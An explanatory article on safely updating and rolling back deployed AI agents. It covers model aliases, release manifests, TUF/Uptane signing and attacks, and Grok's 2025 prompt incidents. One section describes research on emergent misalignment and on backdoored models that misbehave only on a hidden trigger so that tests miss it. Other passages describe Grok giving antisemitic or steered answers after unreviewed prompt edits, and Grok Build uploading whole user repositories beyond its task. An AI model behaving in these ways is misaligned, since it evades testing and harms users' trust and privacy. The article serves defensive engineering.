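# Safely rolling out and rolling back behavioral updates to deployed AI agents

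## What an update to a deployed agent changes, and how it arrives

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools and software that let it carry out a task in several steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a project's files, edits them, runs the project's tests and tries again if they fail. Companies keep changing their agents after release by swapping in a newer model, rewording the agent's standing instructions or altering the software around the model. A behavioral update is any such change that can alter what a deployed agent says or does. A fleet is all the running copies of an agent that receive updates from the same source. An update, along with any mistake in it, can reach the whole fleet within hours.

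The provider makes and serves the model, and the operator builds or runs an agent on top of it. Anthropic is both provider and operator for Claude Code, its coding agent, but an administrator at a business whose developers use Claude Code can set many of the controls.

### The parts of a coding agent

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, defines an agent by four parts: its prompt, its tools, its model (including the version and sampling settings), and the logic that sets the order of its steps. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. Different people control each of these parts, and Claude Code is a convenient example because Anthropic documents it in detail.

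The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Only the provider can change them. Users and administrators choose among the models on offer, and if they don't choose, the provider can change which model they get by default. According to the version history in Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the default on Anthropic's own API changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and then to Opus 5.5, each time with a new version of the Claude Code program. A developer who had never picked a model therefore got a new one as part of a software update, with its name shown in the model menu. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can withdraw a model, which takes effect on new requests within about a minute. A session can also change models partway through. If a safety filter flags a request to Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, Claude Code by default reruns it on Opus 4.8, posts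 a notice, and stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back.

The system prompt contains standing instructions that the provider or operator gives the model before the user's request. Because it is plain text, the provider or operator can change it without retraining the model, and users often cannot read it. In a version of Claude for government agencies, Anthropic lets administrators set instructions that members do not see, and changes take effect with each member's next message.

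An update can also change the settings sent to the model with each request. Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers, and sampling settings such as temperature control how random its word choice is. Claude Code users can view and change the effort level, administrators can cap it, and Anthropic picks the default. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, which leaves control over sampling entirely to the provider.

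The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, calls its tools and passes it settings. Claude Code's harness is a program on the developer's machine, with a version number anyone can look up. Other harnesses run on the provider's servers, including the one OpenAI runs for customers of its Agents API. That harness condenses long conversations to fit the model's limits, a step called compaction. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on October 30 compaction began to run in the background by default, and customers who wanted the old behavior had to ask for it.

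A tool consists of a definition given to the model (the tool's name, what it does, and what inputs it takes) and the code that does the work, and the two can change separately. Since the same October release, operators on the Agents API have been able to replace a session's whole tool list while the session is open. For most kinds of tool, the change takes effect at the next call to the model. The code behind a tool can also change without any edit to the agent, for instance when an outside company runs the tool on its own server, and a user watching the agent would still see the same tool name.

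An agent's behavior can change without a release, because the agent may save notes about a user or project and read them back later. Two copies on the same version can therefore behave differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, reports that users' stored memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

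Changes outside the model can also make a deployed agent worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that a lower effort default, a harness bug and one added line in the system prompt each made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026, while the API was unaffected.

### Hosted models and installed software

Claude Code's harness runs on the developer's machine but its model does not, so the two update differently. The harness checks for new versions at startup and periodically while it runs, downloads them in the background, and switches to them at the next start. Anthropic offers a "latest" channel and a "stable" one, which usually runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. Developers can turn off automatic updates and install a specific older version by number.

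Installed agents are rarely all on one version, because some machines restart daily and others hardly ever. An administrator can set a minimum version, but Anthropic warns that this only blocks outdated copies from starting. It does not end a session that is already running, so a session left open for weeks can lag behind. Changes to settings arrive faster than changes to code. Claude Code fetches an organization's centrally managed settings at startup and, according to Anthropic, every hour after that, and most changes reach running sessions without a restart. In an interactive session, some sensitive changes, such as commands that the harness will run automatically, do not take effect until the developer accepts them.

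When a provider updates a hosted model, the user's program keeps sending requests to the same address under the same model name, and the provider decides which version answers. Nothing changes on the user's disk, and the user has no old copy to go back to. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI kept the same model names and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations, even though the fix was an improvement.

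### Pinned versions and moving aliases

A model name can be a pinned version, which always refers to the same model, or an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. OpenAI's alias *chat-latest* follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Most OpenAI models also have a fixed snapshot for customers who want consistent behavior, but the *chat-latest* page lists only the alias itself. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google Cloud also has Gemini aliases that switch automatically to each new stable release.

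A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but is a pinned version, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. Inside Claude Code, the short name "opus" currently means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, so the same settings file can produce two different agents. An administrator can also approve more models than intended, because an entry for claude-opus-5 in the list of approved models also permits Opus 5.5 unless the administrator asks for exact matching.

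Pinning a model version does not completely fix its behavior. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. It makes no such promise about the infrastructure that serves the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and it acknowledges that updates there occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Every pinned version also has a retirement date, after which its users must move to another version. Pinning is still valuable because it lets an operator choose when to take most of a change.

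### Why a small change can spread

A provider changes a model's weights by training it further. OpenAI describes two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the second, it writes its own answers to many prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. Because the same weights serve every task, an adjustment meant for one kind of request can shift the answers to others.

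Training a model on one narrow task can have surprisingly large effects on its behavior elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to answer questions unrelated to code with violent or illegal advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The effect did not appear when the model was trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers suspect that the perceived intent behind the examples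 matters more than the code itself.

Two further results bear directly on coding agents. The model gave bad answers more often when the researchers asked for replies formatted as code, like the training examples. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would not reveal the problem.

Not every model reacts this way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets of this kind and measured eight types of bad behavior on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the two newest models shifted least. That is encouraging, but each case had only one training run, and the training method may have had little effect on Qwen's unusual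 architecture. The averages also hid large shifts in specific behaviors. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but shifted by 0.425 on deception. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most earlier studies had relied on, while a separate measure of discrimination rose by 0.18.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training can cause broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a persona, a pattern already present in the model before the narrow training. Suppressing the pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They found that the closer a question was to the training data in the model's internal representation,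 the worse the answer. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. If Li and colleagues are right, testers should focus on requests that resemble the new training data, but if a general persona is the cause, misalignment could appear in response to any request.

All these experiments used data chosen to provoke the effect, so their percentages don't indicate how often an ordinary update goes wrong. They do show that it isn't enough to test an update only on the behavior it was meant to change. Changes to a prompt's wording can also affect other behavior. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt was about message length, but it lowered the quality of the code.

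### Hashes, signatures and two kinds of rollback

Customers have to trust the provider to serve the model it named. Files that reach the user's machine can be checked with a cryptographic hash, a short number that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A machine that has the correct hash can therefore verify a file by computing the file's hash and comparing the two.

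Whoever installs the update also needs to know that the hash is genuine, which a digital signature can confirm. The publisher computes a signature from a document using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document. With each release of Claude Code, Anthropic publishes a list of hashes, one for the program file on each type of computer, and it has signed the list since version 2.1.89. A user can verify a download by checking the signature on the list, then computing the program's hash and comparing it with the listed one.

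Those hashes cover the program, but not the hosted model that will answer its requests or the settings that an administrator sends later. An agent therefore needs a release manifest, which is a signed list of the exact version of every component in a release.

A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is good or recent. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature. This is why "rollback" has two nearly opposite meanings. A rollback is a deliberate return to an earlier version by the people in charge of the fleet, usually because the new one misbehaves. In a rollback attack, an attacker tricks a device into accepting an old, flawed version. The device has to allow deliberate rollbacks and refuse rollback attacks, even though the file that arrives may be identical in both cases.

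### An example fleet

Suppose a company runs 100,000 coding agents, installed on developers' machines and all calling the same hosted model. Each does 20 tasks a day, for a total of 2 million. The company ships an update that spoils one task in 10,000, perhaps by deleting a file the agent should have kept. A single developer would run into the fault about once in 500 days and might well blame something else, but it would happen 200 times a day across the fleet. A fault in the hosted model exposes every agent as soon as the provider switches to the new version, while a fault in the harness installed on each machine reaches more agents as machines restart.

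First, the people responsible for an update approve it and sign its release manifest, which specifies exactly what will ship. Testers then compare the new version with the one in use to look for behavioral regressions, which are changes for the worse in what the agent does. Next, the company releases the update in stages, starting with a small group of agents and moving to larger shares of the fleet, and watches how the agents behave at each stage. If something goes wrong, the company reverses the update. Either way, it records what it released, to whom, and when.

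## How TUF and Uptane limit the damage when an update system is compromised

An attacker who steals a company's private signing key can sign a malicious release that every device in the fleet will accept. The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design for update systems that stay safe after an attacker has taken some of the keys or servers. Uptane adapts TUF to cars. Both designs assume that break-ins will happen, and Uptane's deployment guide treats a successful attack as a matter of time. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers have already compromised the repositories of organizations including Apache, Debian, Fedora and GitHub.

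Work on TUF began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers (the programs that install and update software on Linux). TUF can protect any kind of file because it doesn't inspect the contents of the files it delivers.

### Why one signing key is not enough

An online key is stored on a server where software can use it at any time without a person's help. An attacker who takes over that server can sign anything. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, since the device is still talking to the company's server. The company also has no safe way to tell devices to stop trusting the stolen key, because the attacker can produce every signature the devices recognize. Adding more keys to the same server doesn't help either, since the attacker gets them all.

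An offline key is stored on a device not connected to the update server, such as a USB stick in a safe-deposit box. It is much harder to steal, but someone has to fetch it for every signature. Two cars of the same model may contain different parts and need different software, and a carmaker can't fetch the key each time a car checks for updates. Withdrawing a bad update is also slow, because the company has to fetch the key to sign a new list that omits the update, and devices keep accepting the old list until it expires. If lists expired daily, someone would have to fetch the key every day. Relying on a single offline key also leaves the company exposed to one theft or one dishonest employee.

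### Five attacks on a car's updates

A modern car contains many small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) that run its brakes, locks, engine and other systems. In an arbitrary software attack, an attacker gets an ECU to run code they choose, such as a program that makes the brake controller ignore the pedal. Uptane's standard ranks this kind of control as the most severe threat.

The other four attacks can succeed with genuine, validly signed software. Suppose version 1 of a car's door-lock software has a flaw that lets thieves in, and version 2 fixes it. In a rollback attack, the attacker makes the car go back to version 1. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps answering the car's update requests with an old, properly signed update list, so the car detects no new version and never gets version 2.

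A mix-and-match attack installs genuine software versions that don't work together. For example, new brake software might report wheel speeds in a format that old stability-control software misreads. An attacker can cause the same failure through partial installation. When the carmaker sends compatible updates for both ECUs, an attacker who can interfere with the traffic can let the brake update through and block the other one, without stealing any keys.

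An attacker in that position can also block every update. Neither design can prevent this, but The Update Framework requires the device to detect that it can't update.

### TUF's four roles

TUF divides signing authority among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own metadata, small files that describe the software.

The targets role signs the list of files that devices may install, with the size and hash of each. There can be several targets lists, and the snapshot role signs a record of their current version numbers to establish which versions belong together. The timestamp role signs a short, frequently renewed statement that identifies the latest snapshot. The root role signs the list of keys that devices should trust for each role, including its own. The Update Framework advises keeping all of these keys offline except the timestamp key, which an automated process needs.

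Each role can require a threshold signature, meaning that a set number of separate keys must sign the file before a device accepts it. Uptane's guide suggests requiring three of four keys for the targets list and, at a company with eight administrators, five of their keys for the root file. A thief with four root keys could not then sign a root file that devices would accept, and the company could still sign one after losing three keys. Devices count each key only once, even if its signature appears several times.

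Every metadata file also has an expiry date, which limits how long an attacker can replay it in a freeze attack. The more often a role signs, the sooner its files can expire. The guide suggests that root files expire after about a year and files signed by an automated server after about a day.

The targets role can delegate, letting another set of keys approve some of the files. A carmaker might let its brake supplier sign only brake software, and the supplier could pass part of that authority to its own developers. To revoke a delegation, the carmaker signs a new targets list that leaves it out. If a key for any of the four roles is stolen, the root role signs a new root file that lists a new key instead of the stolen one.

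### What a device checks, in order

The Update Framework sets out the checks in a fixed order, and each file that passes helps the device to judge the next.

1. The device notes the time and uses it for every expiry check, so that a valid file can't expire halfway through a slow update.
2. It brings its root file up to date. It starts from a trusted copy that came with the software and asks for the next one by number. A device that holds version 5 will accept only version 6, and version 6 needs enough signatures from the keys in version 5 as well as from its own keys. The device repeats this until it finds no newer version, then checks that the last one has not expired.
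3. It downloads the timestamp, and checks the signatures against the root file. If the version number is the same as last time, there is nothing new and the device stops. If the number is lower, the device reports a possible rollback attack. If the timestamp has expired, it reports a possible freeze attack.
4. It downloads the snapshot and confirms that the file matches the timestamp and has enough signatures. No targets list may have a lower version number than before, and none may have disappeared. The snapshot must not have expired.
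5. It downloads the targets list and checks it against the snapshot, then checks the signatures and expiry date. If the file it wants is not on the list, it searches the delegated lists in order.
6. It downloads the file itself, stopping at the listed size so that an attacker can't fill its storage with endless data. It hands the file over for installation only if the hash matches the listed one.

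If a check fails, the device discards the file, reports the problem and can try again later. The device works through every root file in turn, so it can catch up on several changes of keys even after being switched off for years.

Step 2 also lets a device recover from another attack. A thief with the timestamp key could sign a file with an enormous version number, which would make the device reject every genuine timestamp as too old. When the device learns of new timestamp or snapshot keys, it deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files so that it no longer compares new files with the old version numbers.

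### What a thief gains from each key

A stolen key is useful only to someone who can also get files to the devices, by breaking into the server or intercepting traffic. With only the timestamp key, such a thief can hide new updates by continuing to vouch for an old snapshot until it expires, but can't make a device accept a snapshot older than one it has already seen. TUF's designers consider the risk from losing this key minimal, so they allow it to stay online.

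A stolen snapshot key is of little use without the timestamp key, because a forged snapshot has to match the timestamp. An attacker with both keys can combine targets lists that the publisher never released together, although each list must be at least as new as the one the device last saw. The attacker can also hide an update until the targets list expires, which may be much longer than the timestamp key alone would allow.

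A thief with enough targets keys can sign a forged list that approves malicious software, but still needs a snapshot and a timestamp that point to that list. These may be easy to produce if the snapshot and timestamp keys are on a server the thief controls. The Update Framework also makes hashes optional in the snapshot. If the snapshot gives only version numbers, a thief who intercepts traffic could give the forged list the version number the device expects. A stolen delegated key is less dangerous because it covers only the files delegated to it.

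An attacker who steals enough root keys to meet the signing threshold can replace all the other keys and install anything. TUF's specification advises the company to assume in this case that attackers have already taken over the affected machines, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. If the attacker has fewer root keys than the threshold, the company can replace the stolen ones through the normal process.

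### Uptane's two repositories

Carmakers want to choose software for each car individually, which requires automatic signing with online keys. But TUF forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust to decide what they may install. Uptane resolves this conflict by using two repositories, each with its own set of the four roles. A car that performs full verification installs a file only if both repositories have signed for it.

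The image repository holds images, the files that contain each ECU's software, along with signed lists of which images are genuine. People run this repository and keep its root and targets keys offline. Its lists are the same for every car and might change every two weeks or once a month. The director repository selects the software each car installs. It runs automatically and signs new instructions each time a car contacts it, so all its keys except the root keys have to be online.

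In each car, one ECU (the primary) communicates with both repositories on behalf of the others (the secondaries). It first sends the director a vehicle version manifest, a signed record of the software on each ECU. Every ECU signs its own entry, which gives the name and hash of its current image, the time, any attack it has detected, and a number that changes each cycle so that the director can spot a repeated report. The director compares the manifest with its own records, works out which new images are compatible, and signs a list that assigns an image to each ECU by serial number.

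The manifest is also the defense against partial installation. Suppose the director has sent version 2 of the brake software but has not received a new manifest from the car. The car may still have version 1, so the director should not send stability-control software that conflicts with version 1 until one arrives. Uptane does not guarantee that a group of updates will install completely or not at all, and leaves that problem to the carmaker.

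When the director's list arrives, the primary checks the metadata from both repositories in much the same order as a TUF client. For each image on the list, it finds the same file name in the image repository and compares the size and hashes, as well as the hardware type and a release counter if the carmaker uses them. The primary ends the update if anything doesn't match.

Uptane calls this comparison full verification. The primary must do it, and secondaries should if they can. Some ECUs have too little memory or processing power, so Uptane lets them do partial verification, in which they check the time and the director's targets list but ignore the image repository. They rely on the primary to have compared the list with the repository. An attacker who has the director's targets key and can send messages on the car's internal network can bypass the primary and install anything on such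 an ECU. These ECUs also have no fully secure way to stop trusting a stolen key.

Expiry dates are useful only if the car has the correct time. Uptane's guide recommends an authenticated internet time service and advises against GPS, because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals. An attacker who steals the time service's key can set the clock far ahead, so that all metadata appears to have expired and the car stops updating. Setting the clock back can make expired metadata look current, which allows a freeze attack but not a rollback, because an ECU rejects any time earlier than that of its last update. The carmaker can deal with both attacks by replacing the time service's key through the root file.

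A company that manages many cars, such as a rental firm, can run its own director while the carmaker keeps the image repository. The rental firm then decides which updates its cars get, but an attacker who breaks into its director can install incompatible combinations of updates. Requiring signatures from the carmaker's director as well is safer, but then no update goes out until the two companies agree on it.

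### How version numbers and release counters block old software

Both designs make a device compare the version number of each new metadata file with that of the last one it accepted, and reject the file if its number is lower. This stops an attacker from replaying an old file, but someone with the director's keys can still sign a new one that assigns an old image and has a higher version number.

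Uptane therefore also recommends a release counter for each image. The counter is signed with the image repository's offline keys, and an ECU rejects any image whose counter is lower than its current image's. An attacker who has stolen only the director's keys can't falsify the counter for an ECU that does full verification, because the ECU checks that the two repositories' entries match.

A car accepts an image whose counter equals that of the installed image. The carmaker can therefore raise the counter when a release fixes a dangerous flaw and leave it unchanged for minor releases, so that cars can move back and forth between those. To return cars to an image from before the counter went up, the carmaker must re-sign that image with its offline keys and a higher counter.

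The standard recommends, but does not require, using release counters and raising a metadata file's version number each time the file changes. A carmaker that omits the counters, or gives every image the same one, can still call its system Uptane but has no protection against a director that instructs cars to install old images. Uptane's guide also suggests removing obsolete images from the image repository's lists and making those lists expire sooner. Removing old images can leave a car unable to update if it must install an intermediate version before the latest one.

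### A worked example: the director's keys are stolen

Suppose a thief breaks into a carmaker's director and takes its timestamp, snapshot and targets keys, but not its root keys or any of the image repository's keys. A car's brake controller does full verification and runs version 2.1, which has release counter 2. The image repository also lists version 1.0 (counter 1, with a known security flaw), version 2.0 (counter 2) and version 3.0 (counter 3). The carmaker has so far sent version 3.0 only to its test cars.

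| What the thief orders | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The thief's own program | Refused | The image repository does not list it |
| Brake software 1.0 | Refused | Its counter is lower than the current one |
| Brake software 2.0 | Installed | It is genuine and its counter is equal |
| Brake software 3.0 | Installed | It is genuine and its counter is higher |
| Door-lock software on the brake controller | Refused | The hardware type does not match |
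| Brake software 3.0 with incompatible stability-control software | Installed | By default, only the director checks compatibility |
| No updates | The car stays on 2.1 | The thief can keep signing new lists that contain no update |

Uptane's guide tells carmakers to add a new image to the image repository before trying it on test cars, so a thief with the director's keys could send version 3.0 to every car before it had been tested. The release counter would then slow recovery, because the affected cars would refuse version 2.1 until the carmaker signed it again with a higher counter.

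An ECU that does only partial verification would accept the thief's own program, but the primary would not pass it on, so the thief would need access to that car's internal network to deliver it. If the carmaker had relied on one online key, the same theft would have let the thief install any program on any ECU in every car.

To recover, the carmaker uses the director's root keys to revoke the three stolen keys and introduce new ones. Fully verifying ECUs can receive this change over the air. The guide still recommends bringing the cars to a dealer for inspection. One reason is that partially verifying ECUs can't replace keys this way.

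According to the guide, stolen image repository keys are far more serious. If a supplier's key is stolen, only cars with that supplier's software need a service visit, but if the carmaker's own key is stolen, every car does. Uptane also assumes that no attacker controls both repositories at once. An attacker who controlled both and had keys that could approve images could install anything.

### What formal verification found

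Uptane's guarantees depend on many interacting checks, and a reader could easily miss a sequence of messages that gets past them. Lorch and colleagues used formal verification, which means describing a design mathematically and having software search for any sequence of events that violates a stated property. They checked eight properties, such as that an ECU never moves to an older image, each under nine scenarios ranging from no attacker to an attacker who holds the image repository's root keys.

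No existing tool could analyze Uptane alone. Tamarin, which analyzes cryptographic protocols, often failed to finish because an Uptane update takes so many steps. Kind 2 handles counters and dates well but does not model cryptography, so it reported impossible attacks. The researchers first used Tamarin to determine whether an attacker on each connection could insert new messages, only repeat old ones, or do neither. They then modeled an attacker with exactly those abilities in Kind 2. They also compressed the metadata checks into a single step and proved that this would neither hide a real attack nor create a false one.

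The search reached an answer in 69 of 72 combinations of property and scenario, though the paper elsewhere counts six timeouts instead of three. The search found eleven attacks, six of them new. Earlier analyses had not described three of the six, and the other three are known attacks that turned out to need fewer stolen keys. The study focused on secondaries that do only partial verification.

One of the six is a freeze attack that requires no stolen keys, although earlier analysis had assumed that a freeze attack would require keys from both repositories. The attacker blocks the messages that carry the current time, then replays old metadata. The standard does not require an ECU to stop when the time is missing, so the ECU may keep using its old clock and accept expired metadata. Lorch and colleagues point out that the deployment guide contradicts itself here, because the primary should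 continue according to one passage and all ECUs should abort according to another.

Two more attacks exploit the vehicle version manifest. The director rejected any manifest whose number it had already seen, but an attacker could intercept a manifest before it arrived and deliver it later, when its number would still be new. The director would then choose updates based on software the car no longer had. The second attack delays a single ECU's report inside the car in the same way. The researchers say version 2.1 of the standard addresses both attacks. That version recommends but does not require checking the time in each report, which should expose a late one.

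The study also shows that if a carmaker treats safeguards as optional, leaving out release counters and not raising metadata version numbers, an attacker can roll back an ECU without stealing any keys. It found that an attacker on the car's internal network needs only the director's targets key to install arbitrary software on a partially verifying ECU. An earlier analysis had assumed that the attacker would also need the image repository's targets keys.

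None of the attacks required an offline key from the image repository, which supports Uptane's central idea of separating offline keys from online ones. The study did not focus on full verification, though, so it does not prove that full verification is secure. Its model left out delegation and included only three ECUs. The researchers analyzed the written standard because they knew of no complete, freely available implementation to test. The version in Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that several large carmakers use, omitted parts of the metadata checks. Uptane's standards body accepted the findings, but the freeze attack was still an open issue when the paper appeared in 2024.

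### Practical objections

Offline keys are inconvenient. When several people must sign, they usually hold a key ceremony, where each adds a signature following a set procedure. Five busy administrators may be hard to gather in an emergency. Uptane's guide says that renewing short-lived files with offline keys can be cumbersome, and suggests that most carmakers keep the image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys online. With those keys online, a thief who has a supplier's key and controls the image repository can publish malicious images immediately, and cars will install them if the thief also controls the director.

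Expiry dates can cause an outage even without an attack. If the director's files last a day and its signing service is down for two, cars can't update until the service comes back. An expired root file has the same effect, and only the root key holders can renew it. The guide says an ECU should still start with the software it has, so expired metadata should not stop anyone from driving. But expired metadata can delay an urgent fix, and cars that are offline for months may miss changes to the keys.

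The guide gives no cost figures. It says Uptane should add little cost to a system that includes it from the start, but that the cost of adding it to an existing system is hard to estimate. It also warns that, to save money, companies may skip regular key replacement, which it describes as one of the most important protections in both designs.

Neither design checks whether the software itself is safe, which is their most important limitation. Uptane explicitly excludes from its scope malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build the software. It suggests combining Uptane with tools such as in-toto, which records who carried out each step of building a release and checks those records against a signed policy. When Lorch and colleagues modeled an attacker who had tampered with the software before it reached the repositories, seven of their eight properties failed.

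## Approving and signing a model or prompt update

TUF and Uptane mainly defend against outsiders who steal keys. But in 2025, three harmful changes went live in the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, and as far as xAI has disclosed, no outsider made them.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, people using Grok found a new line in its system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that, according to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. One person acting alone could therefore change what Grok told all its users. Users found the line because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed it as soon as they pointed it out. Babuschkin announced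 no new controls. He believed the system had worked because users could see the prompt and had caught the mistake. However, they caught it only after the line was live, and the line was blunt enough for any reader to object to.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, Grok was answering normally again after a few hours. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review,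 and set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automated systems missed. It did not say who had made the edit or how they had avoided review.

The July change was to code that runs before the bot and feeds into it, not to the prompt file. xAI made the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account that the update unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says its staff saw bad replies on the morning of July 8 and traced them to these lines through ablations, removing parts of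 the prompt to see whether the behavior went away. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system, and it began publishing the new prompt. In its explanation, xAI did not say who could change the code that feeds into the bot or whether anyone had checked how the update would affect the prompt.

### Published prompts and prompts in use

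The prompts on GitHub misled people trying to work out what had happened in July. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*), which made that line an obvious possible cause. But xAI then blamed the older instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of the published prompts. He called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that the GitHub copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

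xAI was still publishing some changes at that point. On July 15, 2025, it edited the prompts of its newest model, Grok 4, and posted the edits the same day, as Willison (2025) recorded. The later record is thinner. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, gives December 2025 as the date of the repository's last update. Either xAI left its prompts alone for five months or it stopped publishing the changes, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Since xAI was editing Grok 4's prompt within a week of releasing the model, five months without an edit would be out of character. In July 2026 xAI also released the source code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the agent's system prompts. Willison (2026) found that the company had posted everything in a single batch, which shows the prompts as they stood that day but not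 how they had changed.

The published prompts have therefore differed from the ones in use at least once, and there is no good evidence that they have been up to date since the end of 2025. xAI still discloses more than most of its competitors. Of the nine companies in the institute's index, only xAI and Anthropic publish the system prompts of deployed products. Anthropic logs changes to the prompts for its Claude apps, but the log does not cover its API, and the published prompts omit the tool descriptions.

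AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that full disclosure of prompts would keep a company from quietly steering users toward opinions that suit it. Disclosure works only if the published text is the text the model receives. A signed release manifest is one way to link the published prompt to the deployed one.

### A release manifest for the example fleet

Suppose the company with 100,000 coding agents, which rents its model from a provider, is preparing release 58. The release moves the fleet to a new model and adds several lines to the system prompt. The manifest might look like this, with invented names and numbers and each hash cut to its first four characters.

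| Entry | Content in release 58 | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Number 58, release counter 12 | The harness |
| Model | Pinned version "coder-6b", weights hash 9f2c | The provider |
| Serving configuration | Hash 41d0, covering the request router, safety filters and sampling code | The provider |
| System prompt | Version 41, hash c87a of the complete assembled text | The harness |
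| Harness | Version 7.3, with one hash each for Windows, macOS and Linux | The developer's machine |
| Nine local tools | For each, one hash of the definition and one of the code | The harness |
| Three remote tools | For each, a hash of the definition and the name of the company running the code | The harness, for the definition only |
| Settings | Hash 05be of the defaults, and the range within which administrators may change each one | The harness |
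| Server-side switches | The required position of each switch | Whoever runs the server |
| Permitted combinations | Four combinations of model, prompt and harness | The harness, using the model name it requested |
| Expiry | January 15, 2027 | The harness |
| Signatures | Any two of three release approvers | The harness |

The company never receives the weights, so it can't compute their hash. It has to ask the provider for a signed statement of the hash and copy that into the manifest. Few customers could insist on this today, and a company without a statement can rely only on the pinned name.

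The prompt's hash has to cover the assembled text, because software usually builds a system prompt from several pieces, such as fixed instructions, the date, the project's name and the user's preferences. If the company hashed only the main file, a program could add old instructions from somewhere else without changing the hash. The harness should assemble the prompt as it will send it, blank out the parts that are allowed to vary, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in the manifest. This doesn't check the blanked-out parts or any notes the agent has saved about a user, so the manifest should also limit what they can contain.

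Grok Build shows why server-side switches belong on the list. In July 2026, security researchers found that the agent was uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), xAI stopped the uploads with a switch on its own servers, and could in theory turn them back on without updating the program on users' machines. When xAI first flipped the switch, the program stopped copying whole repositories, although its hash stayed the same. In the source code xAI released afterwards, an upload function also returns a fixed error, so resuming uploads in that version may require a code change as well.

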